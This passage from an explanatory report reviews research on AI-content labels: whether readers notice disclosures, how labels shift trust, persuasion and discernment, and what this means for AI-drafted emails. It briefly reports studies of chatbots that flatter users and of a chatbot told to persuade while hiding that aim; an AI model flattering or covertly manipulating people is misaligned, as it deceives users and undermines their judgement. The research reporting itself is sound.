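Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of email or any other text. Rijsbosch and colleagues leave text to future work. A census of public detection tools by Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS, published in August 2026, also focused on other media and left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate realistic images or videos. Seven of the 13 companies in the census seemed to have no public detector, and only one company's detector recognised all the images from its own tool. OpenAI's detection rates are the closest figures for text, but they measure whether a company can find its own watermark, not whether a reader sees a label.

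For email, the platform results are therefore a poor guide to P(delivered), the second term in the formula for an informed recipient. A written line such as "Drafted with AI assistance" should nearly always arrive, although an email program that collapses signatures could hide it behind a click. If the only disclosure is a watermark, the tenant's chance of seeing a label is probably close to zero, because her email program would need access to the detector of every company whose tools her landlord might use.

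Some platforms are trying to identify AI writing without relying on marks. According to Axios, the newsletter platform Substack has built in detection software from the company Pangram, and LinkedIn is testing a button that lets readers report that a post "seems like AI slop". Pangram's software looks for wording typical of AI, so it needs no cooperation from the sender or the AI company. But its result is an estimate, and an error could put an AI label on a message that the sender wrote without AI.

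## Whether recipients notice a label

A tenant who gets a message about a plumber's visit may stop reading once she finds the day, and so miss the line "Drafted with AI assistance" even though it is on her screen. The best evidence on how often readers miss a label comes from native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the articles or posts around it. Because the resemblance is deliberate, a small label is often the only sign that what looks like a news story is an advertisement.

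Researchers who study these labels usually measure recognition, which is whether readers correctly identify what the label discloses. A reader recognises a native advertisement, for example, if she realises that it is advertising. To learn this from the label, she has to notice the label and understand it, so a low recognition rate alone does not show which step failed.

### Advertisements that readers take for articles

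The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments that Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans ran with online news pages. In the first, 242 people read two stories, one of which was a native advertisement quoting an executive of an invented company. Its label read "advertising", "sponsored by", "brand voice" or "presented by", and appeared at the top, middle or bottom of the page. Only 17 readers, or 7%, identified the story as advertising. Those who saw "advertising" or "sponsored by", the two clearer wordings, were about seven times as likely to identify it as those who saw the other two. That ratio is uncertain because so few people identified the advertisement. If half the readers saw the clearer wordings, about 15 of them identified it, compared with two of the rest.

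The second experiment used an eye tracker, a camera that records where on a screen a person is looking. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% of readers looked at it, compared with 60% when it was at the bottom and 90% when it was in the middle. But only 17% of all readers identified the article as advertising. If equal numbers saw each position, about 63% looked at the label, so at least 46% of readers looked at it without realising, or later reporting, that the article was advertising.

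Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition*, tested a larger and more representative sample of 800 US adults. Most of them read an article about mobile banking that carried a label showing it was a native advertisement for Bank of America. It appeared on a page from Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Of these readers, 9% recognised it as advertising. The rate depended on how the label looked and what it said:

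| Feature of the label | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Partner content": 3.4% | "Paid advertisement from" the sponsor: 12.0% |
| Appearance | Smaller, light grey text: 5.5% | Larger text on a red rectangle: 11.0% |
| Sponsor's logo | Absent: 6.6% | Present: 10.5% |

"Sponsored content", a wording between the two extremes, scored 9.8%. The logo's effect was only marginally significant. Younger and better-educated readers did better.

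Even when the label read "paid advertisement", 88% of readers did not recognise the article as advertising, though the measure was demanding. After a distracting task, participants said whether the page had contained any advertising. Those who said yes then explained where it was and why they thought so, and they counted as recognising the advertisement only if they mentioned the article or the page as a whole. Someone who had read the label but took "advertising" to mean banner ads could fail this test, as Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge. Others may have noticed the label and forgotten it, since only 40% of those who saw a New York Times or Wall Street Journal page, and 27% of those who saw a Vox page, could pick the publisher from a list of five.

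Still, recognition rates are typically low. Amazeen's Boston University article *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* reports that fewer than one in four readers usually identify a native advertisement in online news. In *Saving Media or Trading on Trust?*, Amazeen and Muddiman also found that readers had difficulty recognizing these advertisements, but they raised recognition through inoculation, which prepares people for a persuasive tactic before they encounter it.

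The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, tested how much design changes could help people recognize advertisements. For its staff report *Blurred Lines*, researchers showed people search results and native advertisements from sites such as Google, Yahoo, Time and the Chicago Tribune, on desktop computers and phones. One group saw the pages nearly unchanged. Another saw versions in which the label was above or to the left of the advertisement, the text was darker, borders or shading set the advertisement apart, and "Ad" or "Advertisement" replaced terms such as "Sponsored" and "Brand Publishing". *FTC Issues Staff Report on Consumer Recognition of Paid Advertising* (2018), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that recognition was 21 percentage points higher with the changes. The FTC concluded that such commonsense changes can greatly improve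 recognition.

Covington's *FTC Studies Effectiveness of Disclosures in Contexts of Search Engines* (2018) points out that the study had only 48 participants and relied on its administrators to judge whether each person had recognised an advertisement. The researchers changed several features at once, so nobody can tell which ones helped. Many people still missed the advertisements, especially native ones in publications with a strong journalistic reputation. Others took any search result that promoted a business for an advertisement. A higher recognition rate can therefore partly reflect a greater readiness to call things advertising, without any improvement in telling advertisements from other content.

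Publishers have a reason not to make these improvements. In *Native Advertising in Online News*, Aribarg and Schwartz (2020) combined click records, eye tracking and survey answers from online and field experiments. They report that a native advertisement got more clicks than an ordinary display advertisement in the same position on a news page, because it looked more like the editorial content. People looked more at the display advertisement, recognised its brand better afterwards and rated the website as more trustworthy when it carried one. A publisher who makes native advertisements more obvious may therefore protect its reputation but get fewer clicks.

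In Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, the researcher Michael Wessel says that many platforms deliberately make their AI labels easy to overlook while still meeting transparency requirements.

### What changes when readers recognise an advertisement

Researchers usually explain what happens next with the persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994. Over their lives, people build up beliefs about how advertisers and others try to influence them and how to respond. They can use this knowledge only once they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. A reader who takes the mobile banking article for journalism treats it as information. If she then discovers that the bank paid for it, she interprets the same sentences differently. She may discount the claims, resent the disguise, or decide that the advice is useful anyway.

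Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues (2020) tested this account in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, which combines results from 61 papers on product placement in films and television, sponsored posts and blogs, and articles paid for by advertisers. They separated two parts of persuasion knowledge: recognising that something is advertising, and understanding that its purpose is to persuade.

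Eisend and colleagues report their results as correlations, written r. A correlation converts to the effect size d, if the groups with and without a disclosure are equally large, by the formula

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Disclosure increased recognition (r = 0.255, or a d of about 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a disclosure scored higher than about 70% of those who did not. Disclosure increased understanding of the persuasive purpose by almost the same amount. It also lowered credibility (d of roughly −0.27) and made attitudes to the brand less favorable (−0.22), but these effects were about half as large. It had no significant effect on what people intended to buy or do.

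Recognising the advertising, the first part of persuasion knowledge, helped people remember the brand but had no significant overall effect on their opinion of it. Their opinion fell when they understood the second part, that the content was trying to persuade them. An AI label has no exact equivalent of this second part, because the use of AI does not reveal a motive. The tenant who learns that AI drafted the email has to decide whether her landlord used it because he didn't care or because he types slowly.

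The analysis also supports the idea that a disclosure works mainly through the people who notice it. The correlation between disclosure and recognition was 0.396 in samples where everyone was aware of the disclosure and 0.209 in the rest. *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, Boerman and Van Reijmersdal's review of 21 earlier studies, likewise found that few people were aware of disclosures, but that those who were drew on their persuasion knowledge. The correlation with recognition also varied with wording, from 0.418 for disclosures containing the word "advertising" to 0.204 for those without it.

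People are not randomly assigned to notice a label, so those who notice it may differ in other ways from those who miss it. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, readers who recognised the advertisement rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who did not. Recognising the advertisement may have lowered their opinion of the publisher. But they were also younger and better educated, and they felt more warmly about journalism in general (60 compared with 51 on a scale from 0 to 100), so they may have judged publishers differently from the start.

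### Where people look when a label mentions AI

Eye-tracking studies of AI labels are recent and small. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to written messages. In it, people at a research institute read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a disclosure. One group then read eight articles with a single line at the top, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group read the same eight articles with a paragraph that explained what the AI had done, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors.

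Readers with the one-line disclosure spent about 19% more time with their eyes fixed on the page than readers with the detailed one, even though they had less text to read. Their eyes also jumped from point to point more often. The difference was clearest for articles that AI had only edited. Prajod and colleagues suggest that a short disclosure leaves readers wondering what the AI did, so they search the article for signs of it. Some participants found the one-line disclosures vague, which supports this interpretation.

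These times cover the disclosure and the article together, so they do not show that anyone looked longer at the short label itself. They also do not show how many readers would find a label unaided, because Prajod and colleagues told participants to read the disclosure first. Even so, six of the 40 participants said afterwards that they had not noticed or had not read the disclosure in at least one session. The researchers excluded all six from the analysis, which is sensible for studying how a disclosure affects reading but leaves out some of the most informative participants on whether people notice labels.

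Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured attention to the label directly in a school experiment in Henan, China, reported in *See, trust, and interact*. They showed 60 high school students social media posts with replies from AI bots, and news posts with AI-generated images. One third of the students saw no labels, one third saw simple ones such as "Image is AI-generated," and the rest saw more detailed ones. The detailed label on images also included a statement that the AI had learned from many images and a request to "carefully discern". The detailed label on bot replies looked the same as the simple one, but a box with a technical explanation opened when a student moved the cursor over it.

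On the news images, students looked longer at the simple label than at the detailed one, but on the bot replies, the group shown the detailed label looked at it longer. The study's design may partly explain both results. Chen and colleagues divided viewing time by the label's area in pixels, so a long label could score lower even if a student read every word. The box on the bot replies also gave students something extra to look at by the label. Total viewing time for the news posts was 2.8 seconds with a simple label, 2.5 with none and 2.3 with a detailed one, the same order as in the newsroom study. For the bot replies, students spent less time on posts with either label than on posts without one.

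People can register a label very quickly when there is little else to look at. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 30 people as they viewed AI-generated and real faces. Each face had no label or was labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human". Labelled faces produced a stronger brain response 200 to 350 milliseconds after the image appeared, whether or not the label was true. A later response, which researchers associate with re-evaluation, was stronger when the label gave the wrong origin than when there was no label. People also made more and shorter fixations on labelled faces, although their first glance came no sooner. Someone with 30 unread emails gives each one much less attention than a laboratory volunteer gives a single face.

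### What people remember afterwards

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these AI-label experiments. The researchers asked 2,870 UK adults to read a real article from The Conversation about protests in California, without hinting that the study was about AI. The article carried either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, each with or without a line underneath. This line was the usual credit for the photograph and "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)" for the AI image. Participants then chose whether to receive the outlet's newsletter, and afterwards answered yes or no to whether the image was AI-generated.

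Without the label, 45.8% of readers said the AI image was AI-generated, compared with 51.6% with the label. There was no "unsure" option, so guessing alone would produce about 50% correct answers. Almost as many readers called the real photograph AI-generated, 47.2% when it had no credit and 42.9% when it had one. Readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so few can have clicked past it.

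A rough calculation shows how few readers the label seems to have informed. Suppose that everyone who noticed and remembered it answered yes, and that everyone else answered as the group without a label did. If n is the share who noticed and remembered, then

n + (1 − n) × 0.458 = 0.516

which gives n = 0.107, or about 11%. If the four groups were about equal in size, sampling error alone would allow anything from about 1% to 20%. The result is close to the 9% who recognised the bank's advertisement, though some readers may have seen the label and forgotten it by the time the question came.

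Neither the AI image nor its label changed average demand for the newsletter, which stayed between 36.5% and 39.3% in all four groups. But readers who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour. That is plausible, but they randomly assigned only the image and the label, and readers who already disliked the outlet may have been more likely to suspect it of using AI. They also asked about the image before participants rated the outlet's quality, so the question could have affected those ratings.

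People do better at noticing a whole block of AI text. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 387 of 2,004 participants, or 19%, wrongly reported whether a page of search results had included an AI summary. Some missed a summary that was there, and others remembered one that wasn't. The label was in a fairly small font, and the researchers suggest that some people read the summary without realising that AI had written it. But a summary takes up much more of the screen than its label, and people may recognise it from its position or layout, so some of the 81% who answered correctly may not have read the label.

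### Telling readers and showing them

The results vary so widely mainly because researchers use two methods. In many AI-label experiments, researchers give participants a hard-to-miss instruction or statement saying who wrote the text. Advertising researchers usually put a label on a page and see who notices it.

| Experiment | What participants encountered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | A statement that AI wrote the message | 94.6% accepted it |
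| Sahebi and colleagues | A statement that AI was the sole author | 77.7% named the author correctly |
| Prajod and colleagues | A disclosure, with an instruction to read it | 85% did not report missing or skipping it |
| Adena and colleagues | A line under a news image | About 11% noticed and remembered it, by the calculation above |
| Wojdynski and Evans | A label on a sponsored article | 7% and 17% recognised the advertisement |
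| Amazeen and Wojdynski | A label on a sponsored article | 9% recognised the advertisement |

The studies measured different things, so the exact gaps between their results mean little, but the drop from the first three rows to the last three is large enough to take seriously. When researchers tell participants that AI wrote a message, the participants don't have to notice a label. This method is good for testing how people react to that information, but it can't show how many recipients would get it from a real label.

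If a label has no effect on people who miss it, then

average effect on all recipients = P(noticed) × average effect on those who notice

In Sahebi and colleagues' experiment, learning that AI had helped with a social media post lowered trust in the sender by 0.79 points. If a small label had the same effect but only one reader in ten noticed it, average trust across all readers would fall by about 0.08 points, which most experiments would be too small to detect. Even this figure could be wrong, because people who notice small labels may react differently from those who don't.

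Warning people beforehand can also strengthen their reaction to a label. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) reports that an explicit advertising label may not be enough to alert people, but that the label aroused more distrust when the researchers added a warning beforehand. An experiment that opens with a paragraph about AI chatbots may likewise strengthen participants' reactions to an AI label, so people may react less to the same label on an email from their landlord, which comes with no such introduction.

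When showing people a label changes nothing on average, as in Adena and colleagues' experiment, the researcher can't tell whether readers missed the label, misunderstood it, forgot it or didn't mind it. Asking readers helps, but asking before the main outcome is measured draws attention to the label, and asking afterwards also tests their memory. Eye tracking avoids the memory problem but shows only that someone looked. Wojdynski and Evans' second experiment is unusually informative because it combined eye tracking with a question, and the two methods gave very different results.

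### From a sponsored article to a line in an email

The rate is probably higher than around 10% for a plain sentence in a short email. A news page surrounds its label with headlines, pictures and menus, while the landlord's message may have only three lines, so an added line is easy to notice. Because her ceiling is leaking, the tenant also cares more about each word than a survey participant cares about mobile banking. "Drafted with AI assistance" is also clearer than "Partner content", a euphemism that many readers can't interpret, because it at least mentions that AI was involved.

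Tenants are less likely to notice a label in a signature line, because they have learned to expect nothing new there. A signature line is more like the line under Adena and colleagues' image than like an advertising label, because readers expect a routine photo credit under an image. Most of those readers seem to have ignored the line, although it said plainly that AI had made the picture. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's study, large text on a red rectangle doubled recognition compared with light grey text, but few landlords would use that design in their signature.

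Readers may also be less prepared for AI labels than for advertising labels. Most adults know that websites carry advertisements, and many still miss the labelled ones. Zhu and Molnar's participants, by contrast, hardly suspected AI use in an ordinary email.

Repetition could help or hurt. Nearly all of these experiments measured a single encounter or a single session, but the tenant may get a dozen emails a year from the same office. If she had an independent 10% chance of noticing the line each time, the probability that she would notice it at least once in twelve emails would be

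1 − 0.9¹² = 0.72

The chances are probably not independent, though. Someone who skips the signature in January is likely to skip it in February too, and a line that never changes becomes easier to ignore. Six of Prajod and colleagues' participants expected readers to skip long disclosures the way they skip cookie banners and terms of use. Many preferred a short label that expands when the reader wants to know more. In an email, this would work only for recipients who noticed the short label.

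Position may matter as much as wording. California requires clinics to put their AI disclaimer at the beginning of an email. Wojdynski and Evans' readers were least likely to look at the top of the page, but Amazeen and Wojdynski explain that this meant above the headline. Labels just after the start of the text, or well into it, did better, presumably because people came across them while reading. A patient who opens an email about her blood test would be much less likely to miss a disclaimer in the first sentence of the reply than in a banner above the greeting.

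## What a label tells readers and whether it changes belief in the message

A patient who notices the AI disclaimer at the top of an email about her blood test could interpret it in several ways. She may conclude that software wrote the answer and nobody checked it, or she may take the disclaimer as a hint that the answer is wrong. If she thinks of computers as precise, she may assume that a machine has checked the facts. Each interpretation gives her a different reason to follow or ignore the advice.

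### How readers interpret "AI-generated"

In the first experiment of *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 1,976 Americans rated the accuracy of 16 news headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. They saw some headlines as people had written them and others as ChatGPT had rewritten them from the full article. Without labels, participants rated the AI versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human ones on a six-point scale. Labeling every AI version "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the AI versions' ratings by 0.21 points, roughly cancelling that advantage.

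Participants did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". The label "False", which a separate group saw on the false headlines, lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by an average of 9.33 percentage points, compared with 2.66 for the AI label.

The second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the US and UK, examined why the AI label had an effect. Some participants saw labelled headlines with no explanation. Others first read one of three definitions: AI had polished a journalist's article, AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, or AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label lowered ratings by 0.10 points among people who saw no definition and by 0.08 among those who read that AI did everything. It had no significant effect among those who read that AI had done less. Altay and Gilardi infer that readers without a definition assume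 AI did everything. The pattern was weaker in the US, where only the "polished" definition led to significantly different ratings from no definition.

They also asked people what the label meant. On a seven-point scale of agreement, "AI wrote the whole article" scored highest, at 5.11. The idea that AI had fact-checked the content scored 3.63, below the midpoint of 4, so most readers probably don't take the label to mean that.

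Readers also use a label to guess how much work went into a text. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words and told them that a human wrote it, that AI wrote it, or nothing about the author. The label barely changed ratings of creativity or enjoyment, but readers thought a story with a human label had taken far longer to write, typically about two and a half hours. Likewise, a tenant who sees an AI label on her landlord's apology may find nothing wrong with the wording but still conclude that he spent hardly any time on it.

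### Whether more detail prevents the misunderstanding

If readers assume that AI did everything, a sender could correct them by explaining what the AI did. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), the newsroom experiment that tracked readers' eyes, also tested this remedy. It compared readers' trust in articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed paragraph of disclosure. Participants rated whether each article was fair, unbiased and accurate, for a trust score out of 15. They could spend a token to see an article's source, and after every four articles they decided whether to subscribe to the fictional outlet.

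| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in all articles (out of 15) | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Decisions to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed paragraph significantly lowered trust in lifestyle articles but did not change trust in political articles. The overall fall in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance. The one-line disclosure did not lower trust, though readers checked more sources when they saw it. Checking sources may not indicate distrust, because more people said in interviews that they did it out of interest in the topic than out of distrust.

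These results come from only 34 people, all of whom read the undisclosed articles first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the differences. Still, they are some evidence against the idea that an explanation removes the penalty. The detailed paragraph said that a human had reviewed the article, which should have reassured anyone who feared full automation. Prajod and colleagues suggest that the paragraph overloaded readers with information. It also listed the tasks AI had done, such as "fact-check suggestions" or "factual synthesis", which may have made AI's part seem larger. In contrast, Altay and Gilardi's two milder definitions gave the journalist the main role.

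About two thirds of the 34 participants still preferred the detailed version, partly because they learned from it that a person had approved the article and where to report errors. One participant doubted that their mother would understand the one-line statement that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process".

Changing a single word in a label does not seem to be enough to change how credible readers find a message. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues labeled public health posts either "edited by AI" or "generated by AI" and found no significant difference in perceived credibility. If anything, people found the "edited" posts slightly less credible. A landlord who wants his tenant to know that he read her complaint would therefore do better to say so than to rely on "drafted with AI assistance" to imply it.

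### Labels about origin and warnings about harm

A label that describes how content was made leaves readers to judge for themselves whether to believe it, while a harm-based label warns them directly. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two kinds of label in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading, such as a picture of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. After an unrelated task, participants said whether they believed the post's main claim.

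In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False". The gap between "AI-Generated" and "False" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. The AI label alone did not significantly change whether people intended to share, like or comment on the post in either experiment.

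Participants partly understood the difference between the two kinds of label. They said the AI label helped them much more than the "misleading" label to understand how the image was made. But they also said, on average, that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, even labels that gave no information about truth. Taking an AI label as a sign that the content was misleading led them to the right conclusion in this experiment, because every image was misleading. If the tenant makes the same inference about an accurate email, she will wrongly doubt that the plumber is coming.

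A warning about harm can also fail to change what people do with the content. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested how 2,610 people responded to warnings about chatbots that flatter users and agree with them too readily.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a plain statement that the system was AI did not change participants' opinions of it. More explicit warnings about flattery lowered their moral trust in the system (d = −0.18) but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

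### Whether a label makes a message less persuasive

Gallegos and colleagues measured persuasion directly, by asking people how much they supported a policy before and after reading a message about it. They chose four little-discussed policy issues so that opinions would have room to change: geoengineering, importing medicines, salaries for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, wrote one message on each, and the researchers corrected factual errors. In July 2024, each participant read one of these messages with a label saying that AI wrote it, a label saying that a human expert wrote it, or no label.

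Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, but this difference was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger. Disbelief in the labels cannot explain why they made so little difference, since 92.0% of the people who saw either label believed it, and excluding the others did not produce a significant effect. The labels also had no significant effect on people's confidence in their views or their willingness to share the message.

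Everyone in the experiment read a message, so some of the 9.74 points may come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. That would affect all three groups about equally, so the comparison between labels would still be valid.

A subtler problem is that 31% of the people who saw no label already thought AI had written the message. The AI label raised that share to 94.6%, so it changed the beliefs of only about 64% of readers. If the label affects persuasion only through what readers believe about the author, then

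effect of learning that AI wrote it = effect of the label / 0.64

At the pessimistic end of the statistical range, the label would have reduced persuasion by 1.73 points, or about 2.7 points for each reader who learned something from it. Even then, the message would keep more than 70% of its effect.

The AI label described the model as an expert, which may have offset any distrust of AI. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge this, and also suggest that the result could be because factual, evidence-based arguments persuade people whoever makes them. They expect a label might weaken a personal or emotional appeal more. Older participants did react about 3 points worse to the AI label than to the human one.

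In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw the EU's design for an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner during it. A third saw the same label, but the card also showed the chatbot's instructions, including orders to persuade people and to hide that aim.

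In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, talking to a chatbot moved participants' attitudes by 12.6 points without a disclosure and 13.1 points with an AI label. The researchers could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. When participants could read the chatbot's instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, because the instructions revealed a motive and the AI label did not. The label also gave participants little new information about the source, because at least 98% of them in every group knew they were talking to AI. A tenant reading an email from her landlord usually doesn't know whether AI wrote it, so Gallegos and colleagues' experiment applies better to her case.

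### Why a message can seem less accurate and still persuade

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt studied a random sample of 3,861 British adults, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of these experiments. Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that resembled BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

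The label lowered the article's accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 3.2% of the range. It did not significantly change support for the policy or general worry about online misinformation.

This is compatible with Gallegos and colleagues' result because the loss of perceived accuracy was small, and people's opinion of a policy depends on much more than how accurate they think one article is. Suppose that a 4.1% loss of perceived accuracy made a message 4.1% less persuasive. The 9.74-point rise in support would then shrink by only 0.4 points, well below the 3-point difference that Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to detect.

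It is harder to explain why Gallegos and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy ratings either. Their sample was smaller, and "an expert AI model" sounds more competent than "ChatGPT". Their participants came from an online panel where people tend to know AI well, whereas about half of the British participants who answered a question about generative AI had heard little or nothing about it, or weren't sure. Familiarity does seem to matter, since the label's effect on accuracy ratings was 0.16 points weaker when Wang and colleagues first gave people a short explanation of generative AI.

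The British experiment is weaker evidence about persuasion than about accuracy. It did not measure support before people read the article or include a group who read nothing, so it can't show whether the article had any persuasive effect for a label to reduce.

Other experiments have found that people are less persuaded when they think AI is involved. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this. It also describes a 554-person experiment by Ballot and colleagues, in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human. So a label may well weaken some messages, particularly about health, even if labels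 made no measurable difference to arguments about little-known policies.

### Whether labels help readers tell true from false

If a label lowers belief in everything it touches, it makes readers more sceptical without making them better judges. To measure judgement, researchers look at the gap between belief in true and false items, often called discernment:

discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items

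A label on AI text can help readers tell true from false only if it lowers their belief in false items more than in true ones. It gives them a good reason to doubt a message only if AI messages are wrong more often than others. Suppose that 10% of a landlord's emails contain a mistake, whether he or an AI drafts them. The label gives his tenant no reason to change her 90% confidence in an email. If 20% of AI drafts contained mistakes, she would be right to lower her confidence to 80%, but the label still wouldn't show her which emails were wrong.

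In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, the AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, so discernment stayed about the same.

Lin and Zhang found a worse result in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. They asked 433 people in China to rate eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, styled like posts on the social media site Weibo. ChatGPT wrote all eight, four based on rumours and four based on experts' corrections of rumours. Each post was randomly shown with or without a red label at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

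The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.209 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. The size of the rise is less clear from the published results. Lin and Zhang give a coefficient of −0.922 for misinformation, which appears to be the change in discernment and not the notice's effect on false posts alone. If so, the notice raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.71 points:

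−0.209 − 0.713 = −0.922

Lin and Zhang suggest that readers see machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as lacking human expertise, which makes a good explanation less believable. They add that people in China tend to view AI more favourably than people in Western countries. The label increased belief in the false posts less among people with negative attitudes to AI, though only for posts about food safety.

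The result may have a simpler explanation, which is that the label only made readers less sure of their own judgement. After a pretest, Lin and Zhang kept true posts that scored above 3.5 for credibility and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Less certain readers would rate both groups closer to the middle of the scale, so true posts would score lower and false posts higher. The study also used only four posts of each kind, so the result needs repeating on other material before anyone treats it as a general effect of labels.

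Labels can also affect how readers judge unlabelled items. In the implied truth effect, unlabelled items gain credibility when other items carry labels, because readers assume that someone has checked everything. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a version of this effect in a survey of 1,354 people, who believed false claims more when the claims had human-made pictures. Altay and Gilardi looked for the effect on unlabelled headlines and found none, even after telling participants that every AI headline would carry a label.

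The medium may explain the difference. A real photograph can seem to prove the claim beside it, but a human byline is little evidence that a headline is true. Most emails are like headlines in this respect. But the EU and California rules allow reviewed AI text to go out without a label, so recipients who assume a person wrote any unlabeled message will often be wrong.

### Health messages with early and late disclosure

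Long and colleagues tested whether a label changes what people learn as well as what they believe. In December 2024, 1,500 US adults viewed four posts about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. The posts came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and as far as the researchers knew, were made without AI. Because the posts were professional work, any change in the ratings had to come from the disclosure and not from poor AI writing.

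Some participants saw a badge and caption saying that AI had generated or edited each post. Others saw a statement that no AI was involved, or nothing about AI. A final group saw nothing about AI until after the last post, when they read that news reports had found the CDC using AI for such messages and choosing not to disclose it.

Early disclosure lowered the credibility of the posts by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, from an average of around 6. It also reduced learning. After each post, participants answered two questions about facts shown in it. Long and colleagues report that people who saw a disclosure knew 17% less of the content, but their statistical model supports a smaller claim. Its coefficient is −0.19 on a logarithmic scale of odds, and

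e^(−0.19) = 0.83

so the odds of a correct answer were 17% lower. Participants got 79% of the answers right overall. If the rate without disclosure was 80%, the odds were 4 to 1, and lowering them by 17% gives 3.3 to 1, or about 77%. The loss is roughly three percentage points, equivalent to a quarter of one question out of eight.

That is still a drawback for a message meant to inform. People who saw a similar badge saying AI was not used learned as much as those who saw no badge, so the badge itself probably didn't distract them. Long and colleagues suggest that people who know AI was involved process the message less deeply. A patient who reads the AI disclaimer and then skims her doctor's advice might remember that one value was high but forget when to repeat the test. Early disclosure did not change how often people clicked a link for more information, though few clicked in any group.

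Late exposure lowered trust in the CDC itself by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. Early disclosure lowered it by 0.01 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. The late group learned at the same time that the agency had used AI and that it had not disclosed it. Since early disclosure barely affected trust in the agency, most of the drop probably came from the concealment, or from hearing about it through the news.

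### Whether knowing the origin matters in itself

Under the EU's code of practice, a label's only job is to tell people where a text came from, so it may do that job without changing any opinions. By that standard, the AI label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment succeeded, because almost everyone who saw it knew that AI had written the message. Readers have no reason to reject sound arguments merely because software wrote them, so a label that made them do so would be worse than one that left their views unchanged.

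People say they want to know whether content is AI-generated. Sherlock Comms' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 76% of US adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell AI content from human content, but only 12% felt extremely or very confident that they could. A large majority of participants in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment also favoured labelling AI content.

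Such answers are weak evidence, because people give up nothing by saying in a survey that transparency is important. Some people may want labels only because they expect AI text to be wrong, in which case a fact-check would serve them better. To separate this concern for accuracy from a wish to know the author, researchers could assure people that an expert had verified a message and then ask whether they still wanted to know who wrote it. They could also require a click, a short wait or part of the participant's payment before revealing the author, and count how many people accepted. Prajod and colleagues used tokens in this way, but participants spent them to learn an article's source, not who wrote it.

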